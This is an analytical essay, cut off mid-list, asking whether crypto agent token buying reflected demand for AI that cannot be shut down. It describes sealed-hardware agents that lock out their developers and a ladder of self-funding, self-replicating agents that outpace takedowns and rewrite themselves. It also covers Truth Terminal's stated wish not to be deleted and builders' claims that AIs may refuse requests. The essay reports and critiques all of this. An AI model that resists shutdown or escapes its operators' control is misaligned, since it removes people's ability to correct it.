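# Does crypto agent hype reveal real demand for AI that cannot be shut down?

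## What crypto agents are, and three ways an AI can be hard to stop

A crypto agent is a program, built on a language model, that controls a cryptocurrency wallet and that its makers present as acting on its own. Some trade, some give investment tips, and some mostly post jokes on social media. In late 2024, traders began buying coins associated with these agents, and within a few months the coins were together worth billions of dollars on paper. Promoters described many of the agents as autonomous, sovereign or unstoppable, and claimed as a selling point that no one could switch them off. Most of the coins then lost most of their value.

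People who bought crypto agent coins may have wanted an AI that nobody can shut down, or just a coin that would go up. The difference matters outside the crypto markets. AI developers train their models to let people stop, correct and replace them. That training is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and several companies now publish the parameters of capable models, so anyone can download a copy and change it. How long the training lasts in those copies depends partly on how hard it is to undo and partly on whether anybody wants to undo it. The agent boom is one of the few times people have put large sums into products advertised as impossible to stop, so it is an obvious place to look for demand for such AI. But buying a coin is only weak evidence that the buyer cares about the agent it is named after.

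### How a crypto agent is put together

A crypto agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces more text but cannot spend money or post anything on its own. Many owners rent the model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the agent's program sends the company a request over the internet at every step. Others run a model whose parameters are public. Truth Terminal, the agent that set off the boom, was a version of Llama 70b, a downloadable model from Meta. The researcher Andy Ayrey made it by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were his own conversations with Claude Opus, an Anthropic model. They came to about 500 megabytes, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*.

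An ordinary program runs in a loop around the model. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) describes this loop in ElizaOS, a popular open-source toolkit for building such agents. The program collects context (the wallet balance, current prices, the conversation so far) and puts it into the model's prompt. The model picks from a list of permitted actions. The program carries out the choice, records what happened in a memory file, and starts again. Trading is an optional add-on, so an ElizaOS agent may be unable to trade.

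A crypto agent also has a wallet, which is essentially a private key, a long secret number that lets anyone who knows it move the money. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, point out that governments ordinarily police money through banks, which can freeze an account or reverse a payment, and that on blockchains generally nobody has that power. However, issuers of stablecoins, which are pegged to a currency such as the dollar, can freeze their own coins, and exchanges can turn customers away. Otherwise, a mistaken payment generally can't be reversed. Marino and Juels cite an agent called Lobstar Wilde that tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000.

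Someone other than the agent may hold the private key to its wallet. The public ledger shows what a wallet did but not who gave the order. Yu and colleagues examined ten prominent projects and could not tell whether software or a person had started the transactions, even for the four with fully public wallets. Sources disagree about Truth Terminal. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) credits it with managing its own wallet. But *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024), a philosopher's account from the week Truth Terminal became famous, reports that it could act only through Ayrey, who consulted it and then acted on its behalf. Lazar's version is more believable because it fits what Ayrey was saying in public at the time.

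Most agents also have a social media account, usually on X, which gives them an audience. Ayrey chose which posts Truth Terminal would reply to and filtered out racist material. X can suspend any account, whether a person or an AI runs it.

People bought tokens, which are separate from the agents themselves. An agent token is a tradable coin with some link to a crypto agent, which may be a share of the agent's revenue or only a name. On Virtuals, a platform for launching agents, the agent and its token launch together. The platform registers the agent with its own wallet address and sells the token along a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price as people buy, until the token is large enough to move to an open exchange. The link can be much looser. An unidentified person created GOAT, the token widely associated with the agent Truth Terminal, and took its name from a joke religion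 the agent kept posting about.

Owning such a coin usually doesn't allow the holder to instruct, inspect or switch off the agent. (The fund ai16z was a partial exception, since its members could make recommendations to the agent that managed its money.) Holders do not reliably share in an agent's successes either. Yu and colleagues compared the gains and losses of token holders at eleven projects with those of each project's treasury, the assets that the agent or its project holds in its own wallets. Truth Terminal's treasury was down while GOAT holders as a group were up. At Aiccelerate DAO, the treasury had gained and the holders had lost heavily. A token can collapse while its agent keeps posting, and it can keep trading after somebody has turned the agent off.

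### From Truth Terminal to the sovereign agents

Truth Terminal began posting in June 2024, and on 9 July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address it had published (Protos, *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*, 2024). The GOAT token appeared in October, and by the 20th the GOAT in the agent's wallet was worth more than a million dollars.

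None of the parts was new, and trading bots had held wallets for years. *The Agentic Web*, by Oasis, says the novelty was a talkative bot with a coin attached that people could gamble on. Oasis has a stake in the subject because it sells secure computing to agent developers. The launch platforms made that combination easy to repeat. Virtuals started issuing agent tokens in October 2024. In November, ai16z, whose name was a play on Andreessen's firm a16z, took off with an agent built on the toolkit that became ElizaOS. *Eliza* (2025), written by the toolkit's makers, presents it as a way for developers to launch their first crypto agent without effort.

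Prices peaked on 6 January 2025. Blockworks' *AI agent sector suffers 44% market cap wipeout* (2025) put the sector's market capitalisation, the total market value of its tokens in circulation, at about $20 billion on that day. By mid-2025 agent tokens had fallen 88 to 99 per cent.

The idea persisted after prices fell. In February 2026, a group called Conway Research launched the Automaton, an agent meant to pay for its own computing (The Innermost Loop, *Welcome to February 18, 2026*, 2026). Its creator, who goes by Sigil, describes it as a sovereign agent with "No human operator required".

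### Three ways an AI can be hard to stop

The word "unstoppable" covers three largely unrelated properties. An AI can be hard to stop because the model resists shutdown, because somebody has locked the deployment, or because no company can withdraw access to the model.

Resistance concerns what the model does when people try to stop it. A resisting model might argue, mislead its operator, or use its tools to copy itself to another machine. The opposite disposition is corrigibility, which means accepting correction, retraining and shutdown by those responsible for the system. The part of corrigibility that developers can target most directly is trained shutdown acceptance, a learned tendency to let authorised people stop, correct or replace the model. The tendency is limited to authorised people because a model that obeyed any stranger's order to stop would be useless.

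Ayrey recalled in the CIP interview that when Truth Terminal first ran, it wrote that it did not want to be deleted and felt sad at being turned off. This is weak evidence of resistance, because the model had learned to write from Ayrey's own chats, it took no action, and Ayrey describes such systems as mirrors of the people who talk to them.

A deployment can be locked regardless of what the model does, usually by running it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. If a program generates its wallet's private key inside the sealed area and never sends it out, no human has seen the key or can move the money. The chip can also issue a signed certificate containing a fingerprint of the software inside. Outsiders can check this fingerprint against the published code to confirm that the agent is running the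 advertised program, a process called remote attestation.

The AI group Nous Research, working with people from the crypto research organisation Flashbots, built a demonstration called TEE_HEE. The sealed program logged in to an email account and an X account that the developers had set up, changed both passwords to ones it had generated, removed the linked phone number and connected apps, and closed every other session. The developers could then no longer post as the agent or delete its posts. But they had designed the program to release the account credentials after seven days, and they could "simply pull the power plug" on the one machine it ran on. The language model ran outside the sealed area. The program reached it through OpenRouter, a commercial service that passes requests on to AI models, and OpenRouter could presumably have stopped processing its requests.

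So a TEE takes away the operator's ability to tamper, and leaves whoever owns the machine able to turn it off. To get rid of that last switch an agent has to stop depending on any one machine. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set this out as a ladder:

- An ordinary agent dies when someone ends the process or revokes its credentials.
- An agent that earns its keep, with expected revenue at least equal to its running costs, no longer needs a sponsor. Its host can still shut it down, however rich it is.
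- An agent that rents new machines and copies itself onto them can outlast any single host, provided that new copies appear faster than people take the old ones down. Qu and colleagues write the condition as λ_spawn > λ_takedown, where each λ is a rate, so many copies started or removed per day.
- At the top of the ladder, the agent also rewrites its own code and tactics as platforms try to block it.

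They acknowledge that nobody had yet built an agent of this last kind. Among the crypto projects, Spore.fun may come closest. Its agents keep their keys in TEEs on a network of independently owned computers, and Hu and Rong (2026) report in *Sovereign Agents* that even its developers cannot end an agent once it is running. But the agents fund themselves by issuing coins, and Qu and colleagues regard dependence on that one source of income as a weakness. An agent that cannot pay its hosts stops running.

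Unstoppable deployment means running an agent so that neither its operator nor its host can end it, whatever the model is disposed to do. A program without any AI can also be unstoppable. A smart contract, a small program stored on a blockchain, has no dispositions, but in most cases nobody, including its author, can delete it.

The last way an AI can be hard to stop is that the company that made its model may be unable to shut it off. When an agent rents its model, the company can stop the agent by banning the account or retiring the model. Hu and colleagues note that open-weight models remove this control. Anyone can download, run and retrain the parameters of an open-weight model, and its maker cannot recall the copies. People who hold copies can also fine-tune them, which may remove the trained acceptance of shutdown. Whoever runs a copy can still switch it off, but no one can switch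 off all of them.

A model can fully accept shutdown and still be hard to stop. Suppose such a model runs inside TEEs on strangers' computers in several countries, with a wallet that pays for the hosting. Its operator later wants to stop it but holds no password or key. The model could comply only if the software passed on the order and gave it a way to act on it, and the software may do neither. TEE_HEE's loop, for example, simply had its model post every thirty minutes. If a model in that position had written "I am happy to be switched off," the loop would have published that sentence and kept posting.

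If a model runs only on its owner's laptop, the owner can stop it by shutting the laptop down, even if the model resists with every means it has, unless it has already copied itself somewhere else. Truth Terminal was close to this case. According to Protos, Ayrey could have ended it at any moment, whatever it had written about deletion.

A resisting model with money and internet access might also build its own lock by renting machines. But a buyer who wanted a locked agent did not need a resisting model, and a lock is not evidence that the model inside it would object to being stopped.

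### What the buyers may have wanted

On the speculation reading, buyers wanted tokens that would rise in price. "Unstoppable" was marketing, a story that helped sell the coin.

On the real-demand interpretation, some users and funders value unstoppable agents for their own sake, regardless of token prices. These people may have been a minority among speculators.

The tamper-proofing explanation differs from both. On this account, buyers wanted protection from operators who might rob or manipulate them. Locking operators out of the agents provided that protection, with the side effect that operators could no longer stop the agents.

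## The case that the craze was ordinary speculation

The heavy losses on agent tokens don't establish the speculation reading by themselves, because people also lose money on things they sincerely want. The argument has to get from what the agents and tokens were like to what the buyers were after, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Most of the agents did little or nothing on their own.
2. A token gave its holder no control over the agent and hardly any service from it.
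3. Agent tokens rose and fell together, whatever each project claimed about its agent.
4. Therefore, buyers were not paying for agents that nobody could stop.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that buyers knew what the agents were really like or didn't care. The evidence for this premise is considerably weaker than the evidence for the others.

Much of this case comes from Yu and colleagues. Two of the three authors list an affiliation with Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and the third lists Ava Labs, a blockchain developer. Both firms benefit when crypto does well, so any bias probably made the paper more favorable to the agents.

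### What the agents did

Yu and colleagues started with about 1,900 tokens that the price-tracking site CoinGecko labels as AI, plus 182 venture-funded AI projects from a fundraising database. They kept projects that presented themselves as using AI, managed money or gave investment advice, and worked in decentralised finance (DeFi), which is trading and lending through programs on a public blockchain without a bank or broker. This left 1,035 projects. They picked ten of these for close study, favouring those with the most users or the highest market capitalisation within each type of strategy, so the ten are not a random sample.

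Only three of the ten traded with pooled money: ai16z, Axelrod, and Alpha Arena, a live benchmark in which language models trade with the organiser's funds. Two moved customers' deposits between schemes that pay interest. The other five simulated trades or gave tips.

The researchers also interviewed core contributors to ElizaOS and Virtuals, the two main toolkits. People had launched more than 17,000 agents on Virtuals by September 2025, and its team described most of them as basic connections to outside services, with "not a ton that are advanced execution level". The Eliza team said that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. Two teams are a tiny sample, but both had a commercial reason to exaggerate what their agents could do, so their modest descriptions are believable. Haseeb Qureshi, a managing partner at the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, said the agents were more like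 chatbots with memecoins attached, according to The Block's *AI agent tokens reel from a steep market correction* (2025). A memecoin is a coin whose main appeal is a joke or a mascot.

ai16z, the largest project, presented itself as a venture fund whose core decision-maker was an autonomous AI agent. In April 2026, Burwick Law filed a class action alleging that ai16z's founder, Shaw Walters, and other insiders had controlled it all along. Walters called the claim "ridiculous" but said the project could not afford to fight it, and settled by handing over what remained of the treasury (The Block, *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation*, 2026). No court ruled on the allegation.

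In their abstract, Yu and colleagues write that many of the sampled projects "do not yet provide clear evidence" of autonomous trading, but in their conclusion they write that most agents do not trade autonomously. The evidence better supports the abstract's wording, since they could not tell who had started the transactions.

Trading autonomously and being unstoppable are also different properties. TEE_HEE's developers locked themselves out of an agent that only posted on X. Yu and colleagues did not test whether anyone could switch the agents off, but a person who has to sign an agent's transactions can stop its spending by refusing. The first premise therefore makes it unlikely that many of the agents were unstoppable, though it doesn't show how many were.

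### What a token bought

The prices don't fit the idea that buyers wanted a share in a fund that an AI managed well. Yu and colleagues give the peak market capitalisation of ten agent tokens and the peak value of the treasury behind each. Dividing the first by the second gives the dollars of token value for each dollar the agent's wallet held. Five of the ten are below.

| Project | Peak market capitalisation | Peak treasury | Ratio |
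|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | $2.72 billion | $22.96 million | 118 |
| Aiccelerate DAO | $275.0 million | $171,956 | 1,600 |
| Vader AI | $142.6 million | $27,470 | 5,200 |
| Axelrod | $22.7 million | $2,244 | 10,100 |
| kotopia | $1.11 million | $1.07 million | 1.04 |

For comparison, the ratio is below 1 for the big established DeFi projects and between 1 and 3 for listed companies whose business is to hold crypto. Yu and colleagues write that both Vader AI and Axelrod exceeded 10,000, but their own peak figures give Vader AI a lower ratio. They may have used the ratio on the day the price peaked, which would be higher because treasuries mostly peaked days or weeks after prices did.

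If the ai16z agent had doubled its fund at the peak, it would have added about $23 million, less than one per cent of the token's total value on paper. The fund's assets therefore did not hold up the token's price.

Speculation is only one possible explanation for prices far above the value of the agents' wallets. Someone who valued an independent agent for its own sake would also pay far more than its wallet held, and some ai16z buyers may have been betting on its popular software toolkit.

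A token might also have provided control or a service, but most projects didn't advertise a vote. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) read the descriptions of 750 projects with AI agent tokens in *Web3 × AI Agents*, a survey they have since extended to September 2026. Only 91 descriptions mentioned governance, voting or proposals. The researchers individually read the 44 that mentioned governance and an agent in the same sentence. In 23 of them, the token gave its holders a vote on the project and the agent was simply the product. Eleven described rules for constraining what agents may do, which is the opposite of selling them as unstoppable.

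AIXBT, an agent that posts investment tips on X, had 421,080 token holders and $3,393 in its wallet in November 2025. Its account was public, so people could read its posts without buying the token. VIRTUAL, the largest agent token at the January 2025 peak, did have a use, because people needed it to buy the other agent tokens on the Virtuals platform.

### Jokes, infrastructure and venture money

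Binance Research, the research arm of the crypto exchange, put AI memecoins at 41 per cent of the agent token sector, toolkits for building agents at 28 per cent, and AI for decentralised finance at 10 per cent, according to the crypto news site The Defiant. It took the memecoins' share as a sign that the sector was immature. DWF Labs (2025), a crypto firm with an interest in the sector, described agent tokens as following the speculative model of memecoins.

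Ante sorted 306 major crypto AI agents by purpose. The types include "sentiment-driven communities" and "immersive entertainment" as well as algorithmic trading and portfolio management. The first two types offer community or fun, and it is hard to see why their users would need an agent that cannot be shut down. Ante also treats autonomy and decentralisation as separate scales, and counts algorithmic control among the risks.

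In *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, Mafrur (2025) examines a related group, the tokens of networks that offer computing power or AI models without a central company. Mafrur asks whether decentralised AI is an "illusion" and warns that these tokens risk being mainly speculative instruments, though the warning applies to agent tokens only by analogy. Mafrur also thinks decentralisation appeals mostly to ideological communities, which slightly supports the real-demand reading because it implies that such communities exist.

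Venture capital is a separate pool of money. Of the 182 projects that Yu and colleagues took from the fundraising database, only 52 also appeared among the traded tokens. The 182 projects had raised $1.87 billion in 229 rounds between September 2024 and December 2025, or about $8 million a round. The published totals don't show how much of this went to agents that nobody can stop. Yu and colleagues write that most of their combined sample is infrastructure, such as computing networks and data services, but they classify 1,035 projects, about half the sample, as investment agents. These statements conflict if both are counts of projects. So $1.87 billion is at best an upper limit on what venture investors put into unstoppable agents, and the real amount is probably far lower.

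### How prices moved

*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Ante that the agent token sector was worth about $8.6 billion in December 2024. Blockworks reported that it had reached a peak of $20 billion by 6 January 2025, although The Block put the early January figure at just over $15 billion. The two figures probably differ because the outlets counted different coins, as there is no agreed list of agent tokens.

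Blockworks reported that the sector's value then fell 43.5 per cent to $11.3 billion within about a week, and The Block put it at $12.55 billion on 13 January. Among the three largest tokens, VIRTUAL, the currency of a launch platform, fell 46 per cent in seven days, AI16Z, the coin of a fund, fell 52 per cent, and FARTCOIN, a joke token, fell 42 per cent. Swarms, the token of a toolkit for building agents, fell more than 55 per cent. Bitcoin stayed at around $95,000 throughout, so the fall was not simply part of a wider drop in crypto prices.

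The tokens also peaked close together. Seven of the ten in the treasury comparison reached their highest value between 26 December 2024 and 14 January 2025. The Eliza fund and the tokens Big PharmAI and TOPKEK had little in common as products, but they peaked within two weeks of one another. Yu and colleagues conclude that a shared story drove prices more than anything the individual projects did.

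People in the market talked about the craze as speculation at the time. Blockworks noted that the agents' value rested on promised usefulness. It also described how the fashion had moved within a year from bets on Nvidia and OpenAI to AI memecoins, then to agents, agent toolkits, AI-run investment funds and swarms of agents, and most recently to AI for decentralised finance. One forecaster estimated that the sector could reach $250 billion by assuming that all crypto would grow to $5 trillion and that AI coins would take 5% of it, without considering anything the agents did.

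Agent tokens kept falling, roughly as other risky coins did but further. On average they lost 93 per cent from their peaks, while SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain where many of them traded, fell 54 per cent from its highest to its lowest point over the same study period. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Reels From a $200 Billion Crash as Casino Crowd Moves On* (2025) reported that an index of 50 smaller tokens had lost nearly 70 per cent that year as retail speculators left.

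The largest falls quoted for ai16z are misleading. CoinMarketCap, another price-tracking site, shows the AI16Z coin 99.96 per cent below its high, and people have quoted an even larger fall. But the project replaced the coin with a new one, ELIZAOS, in November 2025, and the site's AI16Z page tracks only what is left of the old one. Just before the swap the coin was down about 96 per cent, with a market capitalisation of $104 million, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs migrating from 'experimental' ai16z token to elizaOS*.

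The swap diluted holders' stakes. The exchange Kraken carried it out for its customers, and its *Notice of AI16Z migration* (2025) gives the rate as six new coins for each old one. Another four per old coin went to the project's treasury, according to Bankless' *Eliza's Ethereum Migration*. A holder who swapped therefore kept about 60 per cent of their earlier share of the total supply. In August 2026 Walters declared the new token dead too.

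Shen and colleagues followed a fixed group of 275 tokens from April 2025, after the crash, and found that it had lost a further 36.4 per cent, falling from $18.05 billion to $11.48 billion. They also count 979 tokens worth $16.03 billion on 1 September 2026, but that total is weak evidence of a recovery. Their list includes general-purpose blockchains such as NEAR, and infrastructure of that kind makes up about three-quarters of the value they classified.

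When prices move together, that shows a common cause but not what it was. The tokens would also have fallen together if every buyer had wanted unstoppable agents and lost interest in the same week. That explanation is less likely because a platform's currency and a joke coin, which had nothing to do with unstoppability, fell about as hard as a fund that advertised an autonomous manager.

The Block attributed the January fall partly to a need to tell memecoins from "truly autonomous agent software". If buyers had been making that distinction, the tokens of the more autonomous agents should have held their value while the rest fell. Among the five largest tokens, AIXBT fell least, by 28 per cent, and its agent gave investment tips but did not trade. One token in one week is weak evidence, but it suggests that buyers rewarded usefulness, if they rewarded anything.

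### Who gained and who lost

Yu and colleagues inferred the trades of holders of their eleven projects, all on Solana, from daily balances. A rise in the balance counts as a purchase at that day's typical price, and a fall counts as a sale. Sales use up the oldest purchases first. Suppose a wallet buys 100 tokens at $1 and another 100 at $3, then sells 100 at $2. The sale uses up the first purchase, for a gain of $100. If the price is now 20 cents, the remaining tokens, bought for $300, are worth $20, a loss of $280 on paper. The wallet's total loss is $180.

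By the end of February 2026, 925,323 wallets had a combined net loss of $191.7 million. (A wallet is counted once for each project whose token it held.) About 62 per cent of the wallets had lost money and 28 per cent had made some. The top one per cent of winners, or 2,590 wallets, took 81.4 per cent of all the gains, about $1.81 billion. That implies the winners gained some $2.2 billion and the losers lost about $2.4 billion, so nearly all of the losses were matched by other wallets' gains. Yu and colleagues compare this pattern of payouts to Ponzi and pyramid schemes, but stress that they are not accusing the platforms of running one.

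They give two figures for the peak of holders' combined paper gains, $2.4 billion and $3.85 billion. The lower one may be for ai16z alone, which they separately put at $2.45 billion.

The combined loss of $191.7 million is less reliable than it looks. Multiplying each project's average result by its number of holders shows that about $166 million of it comes from Aiccelerate DAO, which had fewer than 10,000 holders. ai16z's 323,320 holders together lost only about $4.5 million. One Aiccelerate wallet had a recorded loss of $56.7 million, equal to a fifth of the token's peak market value. That wallet may have belonged to a founder who received free tokens and still held them after the crash, because the method does not distinguish gifts from purchases and would count the fall in the tokens' value as a loss.

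The concentration of gains is more robust, but transfers to another wallet also count as sales, so some of the biggest winners may not have sold anything.

The median holder lost $3.93 on ai16z, 19 cents on Zerebro and one cent on Truth Terminal, and these three projects account for 90 per cent of the wallets. Losses this small suggest that most people staked small amounts, much as they might on a lottery ticket, rather than spending serious money on a kind of AI they wanted in the world.

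### Did buyers believe the marketing?

However, buyers may have believed the sales pitch. Someone who bought ai16z believing that an independent AI ran the fund may have wanted an independent AI, even if the fund did not have one. They could not have learned otherwise from the public ledger. The people who sued ai16z complained that it had falsely advertised itself as autonomous.

The lawsuit is weaker support for the objection than it seems. Plaintiffs who claim misrepresentation have to argue that the description mattered, whatever buyers were thinking when they bought, and these plaintiffs recovered money. In a similar suit over Zerebro, an investor alleges that the founders told buyers the token would gain value as people adopted the AI technology, while secretly controlling the supply, according to the ABA Journal. These allegations are also unproven, but they concern a promise that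 the price would rise.

Truth Terminal is a better test, because Andy Ayrey was open during the boom about acting on the agent's behalf, and people still bought GOAT. At least in that case, the lack of an unstoppable agent did not put buyers off. Some buyers may not have known, since plenty of people buy coins without reading about them, but those who didn't check can't have cared much whether the agent could be shut down.

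Even a buyer who believed all the claims about an agent may not have wanted it to be unstoppable. They might have expected other people to want that, or expected an independent agent to make more money. Buying a token was also an odd way to support an agent's independence, since on an open exchange the money goes to the seller. Someone who wanted the agent to have funds could send them to its wallet, as Marc Andreessen did with Truth Terminal. But Truth Terminal held a lot of GOAT, so buyers who pushed up the token's price made the agent richer, and some may have enjoyed that.

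The evidence that fits the speculation reading least well comes from long after the crash. In June 2026 the US government switched off Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful public model. The Defiant's *Fable's Shutdown Hands Crypto Its Case for Decentralized AI* reports that crypto builders argued AI should run on networks that no company or state controls, and that traders started to bid up the tokens of such networks. So a story about AI that nobody can switch off did move prices, this time after a real shutdown.

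A defender of the speculation reading can reply that the traders were betting on the story, as they had in 2024. The tokens were also a bet that users could keep using a model after a government objected to it, which is different from wanting an agent that its own operator cannot stop. This reply works well for the traders but less well for the builders who had been making the same argument for years. A few thousand sincere people like them would not be noticeable among 925,323 wallets.

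## The case that some people want agents nobody can stop

The best evidence that a few people sincerely want agents nobody can stop comes from the people who built them, especially those who gave something up to do it, such as developers who locked themselves out of their own programs. Buying a coin is weaker evidence because the trader gives up only money.

For some people, the lack of an off switch is part of an agent's appeal. They argue, roughly, that an agent its maker can overrule at any moment is a puppet, however it is marketed. Nobody can trust it, learn much from watching it or do business with it, because the maker might be behind anything it does. On this view, independence is what makes an agent worth having, and it has to last even if the maker has second thoughts. Some add that an AI may be owed its independence, or that software that must earn money to keep running will evolve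 in ways nobody could design.

### The pet rock

In 2024, people from Nous Research and Flashbots built TEE_HEE, which they called a pet rock, and shut themselves out of its X account by running it on sealed hardware. In a post about the experiment published by Nous Research, they write that Truth Terminal's operator may pass on the model's words faithfully, but nobody else can check because he also has the passwords. They call this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. A promise not to interfere doesn't solve it, since a person who has seen a password can't choose to forget it.

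That is a complaint about fakery, and honest labelling would answer much of it. But the builders also wanted an agent nobody could stop. They compare an ordinary AI account to a tightrope walker wearing safety ropes, and say they want "the AI Philippe Petit", after the man who walked a wire between the towers of the World Trade Center in 1974. On this view, the lack of a safeguard is part of the appeal. Near the end of the post, they describe AIs as genuine subjects with a right to refuse requests that go against their interests. It is hard to know how seriously to take this, as the same post calls the agent a meme.

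The builders announced in capital letters that the experiment had no connection with any token, so hope of a rising token price doesn't explain why they built it. However, both organisations did get publicity from it.

However, the developers planned for the pet rock's login details to be released after seven days, which would let them take the account back or pass it to another AI. They wrote the post while the agent was still live, so it describes the plan but not whether they carried it out. They made no such provision for the key to the agent's Ethereum wallet, so shutting the agent down would presumably have stranded any money in it.

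TEE_HEE is good evidence that some capable people value an AI's independence even when they have no coin to sell. It does little to show that they wanted the independence to be permanent, since they designed it to end within a week.

### Spore.fun

Spore.fun took the idea further by letting agents breed. Its promoters described it as a "Hunger Games for AI agents", and one of its rules was that only an AI may create an AI. Hu and Rong followed the project in *Spore in the Wild* (2025), a paper that came before their *Sovereign Agents*. Each agent ran on the ElizaOS toolkit inside a TEE. Its life went through these stages:

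1. The new agent issues a memecoin.
2. It uses the first money from trading in the coin to pay for its sealed computing.
3. It posts on X to attract an audience, which may buy more of the coin.
4. When the coin's market capitalisation passes a set threshold, the agent launches a child, which starts again at the first stage.

An agent that failed to thrive had to destroy itself. Hu and Rong report seeing the agents cover their own costs, post and reproduce as designed.

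They explain the appeal through artificial life, a field that tries to produce something like evolution inside a computer. Older systems such as Tierra and Avida filled a closed program with small pieces of code that copied themselves, mutated and competed. These systems produced a burst of new forms and then stagnated, perhaps because nothing new came in from outside. A public blockchain is open to outside money, people and rivals, so evolution there might continue.

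A researcher with this aim has a real reason to want agents that nobody can stop. If the developers can rescue agents they like or remove troublesome ones, the results partly reflect the developers' preferences. Even Spore.fun's developers could not end a running agent, which was useful to the experiment and would have been useful even if no coin had ever risen in price.

But the agents could survive only if people bought memecoins, so this environment rewards skill at getting people to buy them. Speculators funded an experiment that other people sincerely wanted to run, and they didn't need to care about artificial life to do so.

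The self-destruct rule complicates the claim that nobody could stop the agents. No person had an off switch, but an agent's survival depended on its coin's market value, so holders could in principle shut it down by selling. But the rule removed agents for being unpopular with buyers, so an agent that did harm while making its holders rich would have survived and replicated.

### Wen's Automaton

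Sigil Wen, the founder of Conway Research, made a more practical complaint in an interview on 19 February 2026. He argued that models are already clever enough, but that to do anything useful online they still need a person to sign in, hand over a key or approve a payment, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). "Web 4.0" is his name for an internet whose main users are AI agents.

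Wen's remedy was to let the agents pay through x402, an open standard for payments between programs. An agent's program requests something from a website, such as time on a server. The site returns a price, using an error code that the web's designers reserved for payments in the 1990s and hardly anyone used. The program repeats the request with a signed stablecoin payment attached, and the site checks the payment and delivers. Nobody has to open an account or approve the purchase.

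Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's published code and instructions, puts this idea into practice. On its first run, the program creates an Ethereum wallet and obtains a key to Conway's servers. It starts with a "genesis prompt", an opening instruction from the person who set it up, then runs in a loop as other crypto agents do. Its tools let it run commands on a server, register web addresses, move money and edit its own code. An automaton that does well can rent another server, fund a new wallet, write a new genesis prompt and start a child automaton there. As its balance falls, the program switches to a cheaper model and drops minor tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero.

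"No human operator required" is a weaker claim than it sounds. It means that the agent can carry on without a person. A person can still end it in several ways:

- Anyone who runs an automaton on their own computer can close the program.
- Conway Research owns the servers that most automatons would rent, and can turn them off.
- The models on offer in February included Claude, GPT and Gemini, whose makers can refuse service.
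- The creator can decline to top up an agent that is running out of money.

Its popularity figures also need care. Nancy's *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course, is Automaton's Web4 experiment* (2026), an article for the crypto news site PANews, reported more than 18,000 registered agents within days and about 1,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to a Chinese news report, 智东西's *华人00后做“本地Muse”，被硅谷AI圈疯抢，a16z和Anthropic都投了* (2026), the 18,000 figure comes from a post by Wen himself. By October the project had 7,300 stars. A registration shows that a person or another agent set up an agent, but not that the agent ever earned anything.

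Wen said in the interview that thousands of automatons were running. He also said he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, that they ran out within minutes, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards. This is fair evidence that he was sincere. It is weaker evidence that the agents could support themselves, since he seems to have been paying for at least some of their computing. He was vague about which of their methods made money, saying that publicising a profitable method would spoil it. He expected most automatons to fail and a few to do very well, as with startups.

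Nancy reported that members of the crypto community quickly launched a coin called CONWAY, whose market capitalisation briefly passed $11 million and then fell a long way. The coin's promoters said that part of the trading fees went to Wen, and his repeated indirect engagement with the coin excited buyers further. So a sincere project can attract a speculative coin within days, and its founder may profit from a coin he did not launch.

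Automaton was arguably closer to a self-supporting agent than ai16z was, yet the ai16z coin had peaked at about 250 times the value of Automaton's coin, CONWAY. Crypto markets were more subdued in February 2026 than in January 2025, which accounts for some of the gap. Still, buyers looking for independent agents would have had more reason to buy CONWAY.

### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, the blockchain on which automatons keep their wallets. He replied to Wen on X with "Bro, this is wrong", according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*. He mainly argues against lengthening what he calls the feedback distance between humans and AIs. People keep an AI useful by looking at what it does and correcting it, and the longer it runs between corrections, the more time it has to pursue something that people don't want. With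 today's models the result is mostly slop, meaning worthless content, but much stronger models could cause irreversible harm.

He also attacked the claim that such agents are sovereign. An agent that thinks with a model from OpenAI or Anthropic depends on that company, even if it has its own wallet. Ethereum's purpose, he wrote, is "to set us free", and by "us" he meant people. Hiding an agent's reliance on a few large companies behind talk of decentralisation would work against that purpose. Wu Shuo Blockchain's *Web4 Outlook* (2026) links these remarks to his early 2025 view that AI done badly creates independent, self-replicating life, while AI done well is like a "mech suit" for the human mind.

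Buterin's two criticisms are in tension. If Anthropic can cut an automaton off, humans can still correct it, if crudely, and the danger is smaller. He can consistently make both criticisms because the dependence on Anthropic is temporary. Automatons could already choose Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. As such models improve, the criticism about sovereignty gets weaker and the one about feedback gets stronger.

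Wen's defence predates the row, which Wu Shuo Blockchain dates to 20 February, so it doesn't answer Buterin point by point. Wen granted that agents might waste their users' money or flood platforms for profit. But he argued that somebody was going to build self-funding agents, and that it was better to do it in public, where a community could watch them develop, than in private.

Outsiders can see from the published code how an automaton works, but not what a particular automaton is doing, which is the feedback Buterin was worried about. Wen expected successful agents to keep their methods quiet. Under the project's rules, each agent must also guard its reasoning and strategy against manipulation by strangers. The creator has the right to audit every change an automaton makes to itself, which helps if the creator is paying attention. But Wen expected agents eventually to outnumber people,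 and many would be started by other agents.

The rules form what Conway Research calls a constitution. It has three laws, and each one overrides those below it:

- **Never harm.** The agent must not hurt, deceive or steal from people, and must do nothing when it is unsure. This law ranks above the agent's survival.
- **Earn your existence.** The agent may live only on honest work that others choose to pay for.
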